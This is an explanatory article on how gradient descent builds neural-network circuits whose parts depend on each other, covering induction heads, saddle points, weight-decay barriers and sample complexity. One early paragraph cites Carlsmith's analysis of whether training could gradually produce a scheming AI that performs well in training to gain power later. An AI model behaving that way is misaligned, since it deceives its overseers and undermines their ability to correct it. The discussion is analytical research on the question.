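# Weak gradients and real barriers when interdependent parts of a neural network must form together

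## What the gradient tells a part whose partner is missing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes a new gradient and repeats, often for many thousands of steps.

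Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. This makes it hard to explain how some circuits form. A circuit is a group of components in a trained network that carry out a computation together, and a component, or part, is a set of weights that does one job. Many components have partners, meaning other components without which they lower the loss little or not at all. If two partners are both missing, building either one alone gains little or nothing. Trained networks do contain such circuits, so gradient descent starts building them somehow, but it is less clear where the first useful gradient comes from and whether some circuits never receive one.

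### The puzzle of the induction circuit

Neel Nanda, a researcher who reverse-engineers trained networks, explained the difficulty in 2022 using the induction circuit, which language models use to continue repeated text. Suppose a passage contains the surname Dursley, which the model reads as three pieces, or tokens, D, urs and ley. When D appears again, the circuit predicts urs. It needs two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A previous-token head marks each position with the token before it, so urs carries the mark "after D". An induction head then searches for a position whose mark matches the current token, and copies the token at that position into the prediction. The induction head cannot work without the marks, which have no other use. Naively, then, no gradient should favour either head at the start of training, and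 neither should begin to form.

Nanda offered three candidate explanations, all of them as speculation.

- Many faint partial circuits are already present in the random starting weights. Most do nothing for the loss, and their gradients average out to zero. A few help slightly, and training strengthens those. This borrows from the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small subnetworks with a lucky start.
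- The weights wander at random until they happen on a half-formed version of both heads, and the gradient takes over from there.
- One part first pays on its own and its partner forms later, much as a light-sensitive membrane was useful to animals before there was a lens to go with it.

Nanda had evidence that the last of these explanations is incomplete. He trained a small network on random tokens in which one stretch repeated. Neighbouring tokens in such data are independent, so a previous-token head does not improve predictions by itself. The network learned the task anyway. Nanda had not checked which circuit it used, but a single head cannot pick out a token by its neighbour, so at least two parts had to be working together. He also doubted the random-walk explanation, because working induction circuits occupy a tiny region in the space of possible weights, and a random walk is unlikely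 to reach it. He thought faint partial circuits were the most likely explanation. His example was a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. The previous token is among them, so the head's output already contains a weak form of the previous-token information that an induction head needs.

That example has little to do with luck, because evenly spread attention includes the previous token whatever the random weights are. This is a structural signal, meaning a first gradient that comes from the architecture or the data and would exist without any chance correlation. A true lottery ticket depends on initial overlap, the small accidental correlation between random weights and the weights a circuit needs. Nanda's first explanation covers both sources, but they behave differently as networks grow.

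Alignment researchers care about this because some outcomes they fear might also need several parts at once. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training by tiny steps could turn an ordinary system into one that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Each step would have to improve performance by itself, and a goal that reaches only slightly further into the future may bring none of the benefit. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong but not decisive objection to that route. He points out that intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space of very many dimensions are unreliable, and gives the example of the belief that an eye could not evolve.

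### Zero, weak and opposing signals

"No gradient favours either head" could mean several things, and a model with only two weights is enough to pull them apart. Let u and v stand for how far two partners have formed, with 0 for absent and 1 for complete, and let the loss be

L = ½(1 − uv)².

The loss is ½ whenever either part is absent and 0 when the product uv equals 1. Differentiating with respect to u and reversing the sign gives the push that gradient descent applies to u:

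push on u = v(1 − uv).

The factor in brackets is the remaining error, and the factor in front is the partner. The push on v has the same form with u and v swapped, u(1 − uv).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the same pair of equations as in the uv example from a linear network with one hidden layer, which only multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. Under suitable starting conditions, each pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs has its own pair of numbers a and b, with an error proportional to (s − ab)², where s is the strength of the correlation. The uv example is the case s = 1. They also simulated a nonlinear network on the same task and found similar learning curves, but warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

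We now set u near 0 and vary the partner. The last column adds a penalty of 0.05 per unit of u, so a half-built part is slightly harmful on its own.

| Partner v | Push on u | Push on u with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

When v is exactly 0 and there is no penalty, the gradient on u is zero, so it pushes u neither toward the useful form of the part nor away from it. When v is 0.01, the gradient on u has a hundredth of its full strength but points in the right direction. As u starts to rise, it strengthens the push on v, which in turn strengthens the push on u. This mutual reinforcement is joint formation, and it produces a loss curve that stays almost flat for a while and then falls rapidly. Making the starting values ten times smaller lengthens the plateau without changing where training ends up.

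With the penalty included, the same v of 0.01 gives a push of −0.04, so the part shrinks. Since the push on v is proportional to u, the partner's signal fades too. The push on u turns positive once v exceeds 0.05, so the same part with the same penalty would grow if its partner were slightly more developed. Such penalties can come from regularization that discourages large weights. They could also come from interference, if a half-built part disturbs values that other circuits use.

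Just after random initialisation, a part ordinarily receives a weak signal rather than a zero signal, so the argument that neither head can ever start does not hold. People who say that a part "has no gradient until its partner exists" usually have the zero signal in mind, which in the uv model requires the partner to be exactly zero.

### Saddle points and local minima

The point u = v = 0 has zero gradient, so gradient descent that starts exactly there stays there. Raising either u or v alone to 0.1 leaves the loss at exactly 0.5, so neither part helps without the other. Raising both to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.490, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to about 0.510. A point like this, with zero gradient and at least one direction that lowers the loss, is a saddle point. At a local minimum, every small move either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged.

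Gradient descent escapes the saddle from almost any starting point near it. From (0.01, 0.01), both numbers grow. From (0.01, −0.02), u becomes negative and then both grow in the negative direction, which works just as well because the loss depends only on their product. Gradient descent converges to the origin only if u starts exactly equal to −v. Saxe and colleagues could rely on an older and more general result that the loss for linear networks of this kind has saddle points but no local minima other than the best solutions.

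More parts make the saddle flatter. With three, the loss is ½(1 − uvw)², and raising all three from 0 to 0.1 lowers it by only about 0.001. A saddle is strict if the surface curves downward in some direction, and non-strict if the curvature does not show which way leads down. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis that reviews this literature, reports that networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles, while deeper ones have non-strict saddles, for instance at the origin. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) summarizes what has been proved about escaping strict saddles. From a random start, plain gradient descent almost surely does not get stuck at one permanently, but it can take exponentially long to pass a series of them. Noise in the gradient makes escape efficient under certain conditions. These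 guarantees do not extend to the flat saddle at the origin of a deep network, where the escape time depends on how many layers start small.

A penalty on large weights can turn the saddle into a real minimum, and whether it does depends partly on the number of parts. Weight decay, the standard penalty, pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size. If the decay strength is 0.05 and every part starts at 0.01, then with two parts the push on u is about 0.01 and the decay pulls back by 0.0005, so u grows. With three parts, the push on u is the product of the other two, about 0.0001, which is smaller than the same 0.0005 pull, so u shrinks.

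Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, proved the general version for linear networks with weight decay and a single output. With one hidden layer, the origin is a saddle if the squared strength of the correlation between input and output exceeds the product of the two layers' decay strengths. Otherwise it is the best solution available. With two or more hidden layers, the origin is always a local minimum, however small the decay. The practical effect depends on the width of the basin around it. Common initialisation schemes place the weights roughly one over the square root of the layer's width from zero, and the paper shows that the basin can be wider than that when the input-output correlation is weak. It also reports that ResNet18, a standard image classifier, fell to the level of a model that has learned nothing when weight decay was strong enough,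 while a simple linear regression never did.

The fact that two parts need each other creates, by itself, a saddle point in the loss. The saddle point becomes a local minimum only if there is also something else, such as a penalty.

### Signal and noise

All of this concerns the population gradient, which is the average gradient over the whole data distribution. Training estimates it from a random batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy. Suppose the gradient for u from a single example has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over n examples reduces the standard deviation to 1/√n, so it takes 10,000 examples to make the noise as small as the mean. If the mean were 0.001, it would take a million examples.

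One batch does not have to contain all of those examples, since small steps add up. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states that a sum of n independent random terms with zero mean typically reaches a size of only about √n. A consistent push grows in proportion to n, so even a weak signal eventually exceeds the noise. However, the number of examples this takes grows with the inverse square of the signal's strength.

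Some optimisers can partly compensate for weak gradients. Adam, for example, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny gradient doesn't necessarily produce a tiny step. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* cites work that attributes part of Adam's success to this ability to cope with flat regions. But rescaling enlarges the noise along with the signal, so it helps a part with a small gradient much less when that gradient is mostly noise.

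Noise can also help. If both parts sit exactly at the saddle, the first noisy step moves them off it, and from then on each has a weak signal from the other. This is a modest version of Nanda's random walk, and far more plausible, because the weights only have to leave a single point, not stumble on a half-built circuit. Noise helps much less when the population gradient vanishes over a whole region, because wandering then leads only to more places without a signal. When the signal opposes a part, the outcome depends on what holds its partner back. In the two-part example with a fixed cost, once u has shrunk to 0 nothing pushes v in either direction, so noise may carry v past 0.05, after which u can grow. In the three-part example, weight decay pulls every part toward zero, and noise has to overcome all of these pulls.

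We therefore distinguish slowdowns from walls. A slowdown is a delay that ends within a training time that grows as a low power of the problem size. A wall is a barrier that training does not cross in any feasible time, because the gradient signal either opposes the part or is swamped by noise.

### How much overlap chance provides

In a real network, a component is a direction or a whole matrix in a high-dimensional space. The closest equivalent of v is the overlap between the partner's random starting direction and the direction the circuit needs, with both scaled to length 1. An overlap of 1 means the directions are identical, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite.

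*Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019) includes a short derivation of the size of the overlap between two random directions in d dimensions. The overlap multiplied by √d approaches a standard normal distribution as d grows, so the typical overlap is 1/√d, positive or negative. That is 0.1 for d = 100, 0.03 for d = 1,000 and 0.01 for d = 10,000. Because the overlap varies continuously, the probability that it is exactly zero is zero. Random initialisation therefore removes the exact zero that the naive puzzle assumes, but the nonzero overlap it provides shrinks as the dimension rises.

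A wide network has many random candidates for each job, and the best of them gets the strongest start. At d = 1,000, slightly fewer than one candidate in 1,000 exceeds an overlap of 0.10, so the best of 1,000 reaches about that level, three times the typical value. Reaching 0.20 would take on the order of ten billion candidates. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of these extreme angles. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) gives a simpler bound. Among 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, the probability is at least 99.9% that none of the roughly 500,000 pairs has an overlap above about 0.20.

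These figures limit how much the lottery-ticket explanation can account for. *Mathematics of Data Science* derives the standard bound on the tail of a normal distribution, which puts the chance of an overlap of 0.5 at d = 1,000 below one in 10⁵⁴. No network of any conceivable width contains a half-formed component of that size by luck. It does contain many candidates with an overlap of a few hundredths, and the gradient has to form the rest of the component.

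If both partners start with an overlap of 0.03, the product uv is about 0.001, and the circuit's contribution to the loss is too small to see on an ordinary plot. The gradient on each part is 0.03, about thirty times larger, because it depends on the partner's overlap and not on the product. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the parts receive no gradient. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes a related process in narrow networks whose hidden units start out almost interchangeable. The plateau ends when small initial differences in the overlaps grow exponentially along an unstable direction.

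However, about half of all random overlaps are negative. In the uv model this hardly matters, because two negative parts make as good a circuit as two positive ones, and a mismatched pair soon comes to agree in sign. The sign matters more in a circuit without that symmetry. If v works only when it is positive and it starts at −0.01, the push on u is −0.01, away from its useful form, until something else raises v. Having many candidates helps, because about half of them start with the right sign. A structural signal avoids the problem. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 earlier tokens puts 0.01 of it on the previous token, and attention weights are never negative.

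## Toy models: growth from a small random overlap

The uv model has one number for each part, so it leaves out the portion of a random starting component that is irrelevant to the circuit. In a vector with 10,000 random entries, that portion accounts for almost all of the length. In 2022, alignment researchers Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris used a model simple enough to work through by hand to study what happens to both the irrelevant portion and the small useful one.

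### Two vectors that have to match

Their target is a rank-one matrix, a table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is a_i times b_j, for two fixed vectors a and b. The model has two vectors of its own, x and y, which start out random. The loss adds up the squared errors over all entries:

L = ½ Σ (a_i b_j − x_i y_j)².

Gradient descent with small steps then gives

rate of change of x = (b·y) a − |y|² x

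rate of change of y = (a·x) b − |x|² y.

The dot product b·y measures how well y already matches its target, so the first term moves x toward a at a speed set by b·y. The second term shrinks x in every direction. At the start, nearly everything the model outputs is wrong, so outputting less lowers the loss.

Let a and b have length 1, and let p be the component of x along a and q the component of y along b. Then p changes at the rate q − |y|²p, while the rest of x has no growth term and only shrinks, as does the rest of y. Once these remaining parts, set by the random starting values, have decayed, |y|² equals q² and p changes at the rate q(1 − pq). This is the rate for u in the uv model, so the uv model describes training from that point on.

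Suppose x and y both start with length 1 and a positive overlap of 0.01, the typical size in 10,000 dimensions. Solving the equations numerically gives the following losses, where one unit of time is 100 gradient steps at a step size of 0.01.

| Time | Loss | Overlap of each vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

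The first fall in the loss, from 1.00 to about 0.5, comes almost entirely from shrinkage, since a model that outputs zero has a loss of 0.5. The loss then plateaus, falling by little more than 0.01 between times 2 and 3 even though the overlap more than doubles. After that, it drops sharply. Jermyn and Shlegeris found the same sequence in their simulations and argued that tasks of this kind account for at least some of the plateaus and sudden drops seen in training. They left open whether other causes can produce the same curve.

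A reader asked whether removing the shrinking term from the loss would let the vectors learn the right direction from the start. Jermyn replied that the right component would still have to grow, and that the wrong one would remain.

### More targets at once

The rank of a matrix is the number of vector pairs needed to build it. Jermyn and Shlegeris repeated the experiment in 100 dimensions with ranks of 1, 10 and 100, giving the model as many pairs as the target had. At rank 10 the curve kept its shape but the plateau was longer. At rank 100, the maximum, there was no plateau, and the loss went from its fast initial decay into a slow power-law decline.

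The full-rank result occurs because each part has a strong signal from the beginning. With one target direction, a random vector of length 1 has a useful component of about 0.1. With ten, it has a component of about 0.32 within the space they span. A hundred target directions span the whole space, so all of the vector is useful. The model also has more freedom, because the learned vectors only need to span the right space together and need not match the targets one by one.

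By this argument the plateau should be shorter at rank 10 than at rank 1, and Jermyn and Shlegeris say that each single target's plateau shortens as the rank rises. They also say that different vectors grow at different rates, which makes the drop more gradual. This may be why the whole curve took longer. Saxe and colleagues showed that in linear networks the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength, so the weakest of ten patterns can finish long after the strongest. Vectors can also interfere with each other. Jermyn reads the curves as showing that in some runs at rank 2 and above, two learned vectors grew toward the same target until one turned away toward another.

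Jermyn and several readers then tested how much of this depends on plain gradient descent and squared error.

- With the Adam optimiser, most of the behaviour was the same, but the plateau returned at rank 100 in every run Jermyn tried. He suspected that Adam makes the vectors grow at more similar rates, so that more of them compete for one target. He had only a few runs, and another commenter warned against reading much into them.
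- AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, simply sped up learning at rank 1.
- Weight decay with plain gradient descent prolonged the initial shrinking phase, across ten random starts.
- Cross-entropy, the loss that language models usually train on, produced two plateaus at rank 2. At rank 10 Jermyn had trouble getting the model to the best solution at all, while the full-rank case behaved as before.

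The plateau is thus fairly robust at low rank, but its length, and whether it appears at high rank, depend on the optimiser and the loss.

### How the delay grows with the number of parts

A circuit may need more than two parts. Take k parts of equal size u and the loss ½(1 − uᵏ)². The push on each part is the product of the other k − 1, multiplied by the remaining error, which is close to 1 for as long as u is small. Writing u′ for the rate of change of u, this gives

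u′ = u^(k−1).

If each of the k parts starts at size ε, they reach a size of about 1 after a time of ln(1/ε) for k = 2 and (ε^−(k−2) − 1)/(k − 2) for k ≥ 3.

| Parts | Time from ε = 0.1 | Time from ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9 | about 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 330 | 330,000 |

With a step size of 0.01, the right-hand column runs from 460 steps for two parts to 33 million for five.

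Almost all of this time goes into the first small gains. Two parts take the same 0.7 units for every doubling, but three parts that start at 0.01 spend half of the total wait getting to 0.02, and four parts spend three quarters of it. After 90 of the 100 units, the three parts have only reached 0.1, and their product is 0.001. The loss would show no visible change until shortly before the end. A somewhat larger initial overlap therefore saves much of the wait.

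If each part starts at the typical size of a random overlap in d dimensions, 1/√d, the wait is about ½ ln d for two parts, √d for three and d/2 for four. These waits grow no faster than a low power of d, so they count as slowdowns. Ten parts would need about d⁴/8, which is more than 10¹⁵ time units at d = 10,000. No training run lasts that long, even though the gradient points the right way throughout. These times also assume the exact population gradient, and estimating such a weak gradient from noisy batches takes additional computation.

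The delay depends on how many parts start small. In another calculation, Saxe and colleagues held the starting strength of the whole product fixed as they added layers, and found that the delay stays finite however deep the network is. They confirmed this with linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, starting each pattern at a strength of 0.001. The equation above shows the same effect. Ten parts that each start at 0.4 have about the same product as two parts that each start at 0.01, and they take roughly 200 units of time, whereas ten parts that each start at 0.01 take 10¹⁵.

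The growth law carries over to larger networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) derives it for linear networks with full weight matrices. Networks with one hidden layer escape the saddle at the origin exponentially, while deeper ones follow a power law that is slow at first and then accelerates sharply. Rawal and DeWeese proved a version for networks with smooth nonlinear activations. If r layers start at scale ε and the others at normal size, the first escape takes a constant time for r = 1, a time proportional to log(1/ε) for r = 2, and a time proportional to ε^−(r−2) for larger r. Width, total depth and the choice of activation function change only the constant in front. Rawal and DeWeese tested r from 1 to 6 by fitting this constant at one starting scale and using it to predict the escape times at the others. The predictions agreed closely with the simulations.

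The theorem requires the target to correlate linearly with the inputs, because near the saddle the network behaves like a linear one and can pick up only linear correlations. Without this correlation, the gradient on the parts is weaker than the growth law implies, or absent.

### Supplying some of the parts

If the delay comes from parts waiting for one another, then providing some of them ready-made should shorten it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, checked this by extending Jermyn and Shlegeris's model to three vectors, a, b and c, with the loss

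L = ½ Σ (a*_i b*_j c*_k − a_i b_j c_k)²,

where the stars mark the targets. When all three vectors learned together, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. With c fixed at its target from the start, training went faster but the plateau and the drop remained. With both b and c fixed, the plateau vanished and the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve.

The equation for equal parts predicts this order. Three free parts grow as u′ = u². If one is fixed at full strength, the other two grow as u′ = u. If two are fixed, the last grows as u′ = 1 − u. Its signal is strongest at the start, when the error is largest, so it grows without an initial delay.

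Singh and colleagues also proved that the point where all three vectors are zero is a non-strict saddle. Every second derivative of the loss is zero there, so they had to construct a direction along which the loss falls.

The toy model also shows that a sudden change in one component during ordinary training is not evidence that the component itself is hard to learn. Singh and colleagues let all three vectors learn and tracked both a's alignment with its target and the loss the model would have at each moment if b and c were already perfect. Both measures stayed flat and then changed abruptly, although a learns smoothly when b and c are present. They then held parts of real transformers fixed in the same way.

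### Parts that start with the wrong sign

Every overlap so far has been positive, but Jermyn and Shlegeris encountered negative ones when they modelled an attention head, which has two pairs of matrices. One pair determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the other determines what it copies from them. They left out the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, and used a loss they considered artificial, but they kept the requirement that all four matrices be close to their targets at once.

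In this model, the overlap between the other pair of matrices and its target multiplies the useful term in the gradient on one matrix. In a random start, this overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. When it is negative, the term pushes the matrix away from the target, even without a penalty. Jermyn and Shlegeris nevertheless expected training to succeed, because flipping the signs of any two matrices leaves the head unchanged, so there are many good solutions and one is probably nearby. Their rank-2 run showed a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

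A product of three numbers shows why recovery is the normal outcome. Suppose the loss is ½(1 − uvw)² and training starts at u = −0.01, v = 0.02 and w = 0.03, so the product is negative. The push on u is approximately vw, or +0.0006, so u rises toward zero. The push on v is approximately uw, or −0.0003, and the push on w is approximately uv, or −0.0002, so both fall toward zero. The outcome depends on which of the three reaches zero first.

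Saxe and colleagues had shown that the difference between the squares of any two factors stays constant during training. The squares of u, v and w therefore all fall by the same amount, and u, the smallest in magnitude, reaches zero first. By then each square has fallen by 0.0001, which leaves v at about 0.017 and w at about 0.028. Their product still pushes u upward, so u becomes positive. From then on, all three factors are pushed in the right direction and grow.

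Because of the detour, the three parts take about 88 time units to reach full size from u = −0.01, compared with about 50 from u = +0.01. The opposing signal pushes u toward the correct sign and so removes itself. A near tie between the two smallest factors lengthens the delay, but as in the two-part model, this correction fails only when they are exactly equal in size. Both then shrink toward zero together, and neither crosses it.

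Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved the general result for a product of k numbers. If the product starts with the opposite sign from the target and no two factors are too close in size, exactly one factor changes sign and gradient descent then converges. His example has seven factors near 1 and a target of −1. All seven shrink, so the product becomes tiny and progress almost stops until one factor turns negative and the others start to grow.

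Shamir mainly studies how long this takes. For standard random starting values, the number of steps grows exponentially with k. That is a modest constant for two or three parts, but it makes training a long chain impractical. Shamir then replaced the numbers with 25 × 25 matrices and trained products of two to eight of them. The time again seemed to grow exponentially with depth in two of three initialisation schemes, but not in the third. A single number has to pass through zero to change sign, whereas a matrix can often go around it. Shamir also tried other objectives and concluded that the exponential delay is possible with matrices but not particularly common.

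As with two parts, none of this guarantees recovery in a circuit that lacks the sign symmetry of a product.

### A cost on every part

In all of these models, given time, random starting values lead to the solution. This changes if every part also has a cost. With weight decay of strength λ, the growth equation for k equal parts becomes

u′ = u^(k−1) − λu.

The following derivation is our own illustration, not a published result. For two parts, the right-hand side is (1 − λ)u, so they grow from any starting size if λ is below 1. For three parts, it is u(u − λ), so they grow only if they start above λ. For four parts, it is u(u² − λ), so they grow only if they start above √λ.

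With decay λ = 0.02 and a starting size of 0.03, three parts start above their threshold of 0.02 and reach full size after about 54 units of time, compared with 32 without the decay. Four parts would have to start above 0.14 to grow, so they shrink instead, losing half their size in about 36 units. As they shrink, the push from their partners weakens further. Yet the complete four-part circuit would be stable under the same decay, with a total loss, penalty included, of about 0.04 compared with 0.5 at zero. The gradient leads away from this much better solution, so the circuit faces a true local barrier and waiting longer does not help.

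The threshold for k parts is λ^(1/(k−2)), which rises quickly with k. If the circuit's benefit is weaker, with s·u^(k−1) in place of u^(k−1), the threshold becomes (λ/s)^(1/(k−2)). With a decay of λ = 0.0001 and s = 1, the threshold for four parts is 0.01, so parts that start at 0.03 grow. With s = 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.1 and the same parts die out. Circuits that help on only a small share of the data are therefore the most vulnerable to decay.

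Ziyin and colleagues found a matching exponent for deep linear networks. For a network with k layers of weights, they estimate that the radius of the basin around zero grows with the ratio of weight decay to signal strength raised to the power 1/(k − 2). They also trained nonlinear networks with three layers of weights and a width of 32, using a standard initialisation. When the correlation between inputs and outputs was weak enough, these networks stayed at zero, while a linear regression on the same data still learned something. So the barrier appears in networks that people might train in practice, at least on tasks with a very weak signal.

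Two papers describe the same change as a phase transition. According to *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022), a network with one hidden layer goes through a second-order transition as weight decay falls, in which the useful solution grows continuously from zero. With two or more hidden layers, the transition is first-order, and the useful solution appears away from zero with a barrier in between. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) extends this to the patterns that a deep linear network learns in succession, each with its own barrier. If noiseless training settles in the wrong minimum, it stays there even after lower weight decay makes the other minimum better.

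Noise can carry the weights over the ridge. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* relates the amount of noise required to the latent heat of a physical transition, such as the energy ice absorbs as it melts. Whether ordinary training supplies enough noise depends on the height of the ridge, so a barrier in the noiseless equations does not necessarily stop learning in practice.

In a wide network, some candidates start with a larger overlap by chance. The best of 1,000 candidates in 1,000 dimensions starts at 0.10, but even if all four parts started there, they would shrink at λ = 0.02 and would grow only if λ were below 0.01. The circuit can also form if another task already keeps one of the four parts at full strength. The remaining three then follow the three-part equation, for which a start of 0.03 is enough.

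## Finding one hidden direction in high-dimensional data

The toy models of Jermyn and Shlegeris follow the exact population gradient. When the signal is weak, estimating that gradient from examples can take far more work than the growth itself. Theorists have calculated the amount of work in detail for a task with a single hidden direction.

Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its label y = f(z) depends on x only through z = θ·x, where θ is a fixed vector of length 1. The model uses the same f, but θ is hidden from it. It predicts f(w·x), where w is a trainable vector of length 1, and training succeeds if w ends up pointing along θ. The overlap m = w·θ measures progress. Because w starts in a random direction, m starts at a size of about 1/√d, with either sign.

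### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, showed that the population loss depends on w only through m:

L = constant − 2(u₁²m + u₂²m² + u₃²m³ + …).

The number u_j measures how strongly f correlates with the jth Hermite polynomial. Apart from scale, the first three of these polynomials are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent k is the smallest j, counting from 1, for which u_j is not zero. While m is small, the term in mᵏ outweighs all later terms, so m grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1). Equal parts that depend on one another follow the same growth law when there are k of them. If k is 2 or more, w in effect depends on itself, because it receives a signal only to the extent that it already overlaps with θ.

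The exponent is 1 for z, z³ and ReLU (the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero), 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z. An exponent of 1 means that y correlates with z, so the average of y·x over many examples points along θ. Bruna and Hsu (2025) show in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* that this average becomes accurate once the number of examples is well above d. For z³ − 3z, y and z are uncorrelated, because the average of yz is the average of z⁴ minus three times the average of z², which is 3 − 3 = 0.

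That zero depends on an exact cancellation. If the inputs had variance 1.1, the average slope of z³ − 3z would be 0.3 instead of 0, and the exponent would drop to 1. An exponent of 3 or more therefore requires a target that happens to produce such a cancellation under the input distribution.

The same task can give a weak, zero or opposing signal, depending on the function the learner uses. If that function is wrong, each u_j² in the loss becomes the product of a coefficient of the true function and one of the learner's. Suppose the labels are z² − 1 and the learner fits them with a linear function. All the products are zero, so the population loss is flat and w moves randomly over the sphere without converging to θ. If the learner instead fits them with −(z² − 1), the product is negative and the gradient pushes m back toward 0. According to Ben Arous and colleagues, training from a random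 start would then not escape the region near m = 0 in polynomial time.

### Search and descent

Ben Arous and colleagues analysed online SGD, a form of stochastic gradient descent that uses one new example at each step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. Each step moves w along the gradient and then rescales w to length 1. Training has two phases. In the search phase, m grows from about 1/√d to a size that does not shrink as d increases. In the descent phase, m grows from there to nearly 1.

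The number of examples that the search needs depends on the information exponent:

- order d for k = 1
- order d log d for k = 2
- order d^(k−1) for k = 3 or more.

To prove success, Ben Arous and colleagues needed somewhat more data than the list gives, by a factor of log d for k = 2 and (log d)² for larger k. They also proved that with far fewer examples than the list gives, m stays near zero throughout. When k is 3 or more, this proof assumes sufficiently small steps, and for larger steps they could rule out success only up to about d^(k/2) examples.

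The following table gives the figures for d = 1,000, ignoring constants and the extra logarithms. The third column assumes that the learner has the exact population gradient.

| Exponent k | Push on m at the start | Steps without noise | Examples for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 32 million | 1 trillion |

The descent phase takes on the order of 1,000 examples in every row, so for k = 3 the learner uses about 99.9% of its data on the search. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with d in every case, but at k = 5 the exponent is large enough to make training impractical.

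Simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues at d = 3,000 show the same division. They used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. From random starts, the runs used almost all of their data to reach a sizeable overlap, and their paths differed widely. When both functions instead started at an overlap of 0.5, with 1.5 million examples each, all runs converged quickly along nearly the same path, so z³ − 3z is hard only at the beginning.

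### Why noise raises the cost

The third column of the table follows from the growth law alone. A step of size δ/d adds about (δ/d)·m^(k−1) to the overlap. Starting from 1/√d, the overlap therefore takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps to grow when k is 3 or more. Training becomes unstable when δ exceeds about 1.

The gradient from a single example has a length of about √d, and nearly all of it points in directions unrelated to θ. Over T steps, these sideways movements accumulate to a squared length of about δ²T/d, and rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks m. Random movement along θ also accumulates, to about δ√T/d, and can cancel the starting overlap of 1/√d. Both effects stay small enough only if δ²T/d is at most about 1.

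A long search therefore needs small steps, which make it longer still. Solving T = d^(k/2)/δ and δ = √(d/T) together gives T = d^(k−1), the count in the theorem. For k = 5 and d = 1,000, δ has to be about 0.00003, which raises the number of steps from 32 million to a trillion. The result also agrees with the rule that the number of examples grows with the inverse square of the signal, since the signal starts at d^(−(k−1)/2).

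### Starting on the wrong side

The theorem on success assumes that w starts on the half of the sphere where m is zero or positive. A random start satisfies this half the time. The outcome on the other half depends on whether k is even or odd, because the push is proportional to m^(k−1).

If k is even, a negative m is pushed toward −1. For an even function such as z², reaching −1 is as good as reaching +1, since −θ gives the same predictions as θ.

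If k is odd, the push is positive on both sides of m = 0, so a negative m rises toward 0. With k = 1, the push is constant and carries m past 0. With k = 3 or more, it shrinks as m approaches 0, and the population gradient alone never carries w past that point. Noise can carry it past, because the random movement along θ over the whole search is about as large as the starting overlap. Ben Arous and colleagues expect similar results from these starts if the noise along θ spreads out enough, but they did not prove this. Without such a condition, a vector that starts at exactly m = 0 can stay there forever.

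### When one direction supplies the signal for the next

A target can depend on several hidden directions, and learning one of them can make another much easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four hidden coordinates, with inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1:

- a staircase, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- a single product, z₁z₂z₃z₄, which is an example of a parity function.

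One neuron's weights on these coordinates, w₁ to w₄, all start at about 1/√d in size. In the staircase, the term z₁ pushes on w₁ at full strength from the first step. The term z₁z₂ pushes on w₂ in proportion to w₁, so this push is weak at first but becomes about √d times stronger once w₁ has grown to order 1. At d = 1,000, that is about 30 times stronger. After w₂ has grown, the push from z₁z₂z₃ on w₃ strengthens in the same way, and so on. Learning the whole staircase takes on the order of d steps, or about 1,000.

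The single product has no term that is useful by itself, so all four weights have to grow together, each from an initial gradient of about 0.00003 at d = 1,000. This takes on the order of d³ steps, or a billion. The staircase, by contrast, matches Nanda's explanation, in which one part is useful on its own and its partner forms later.

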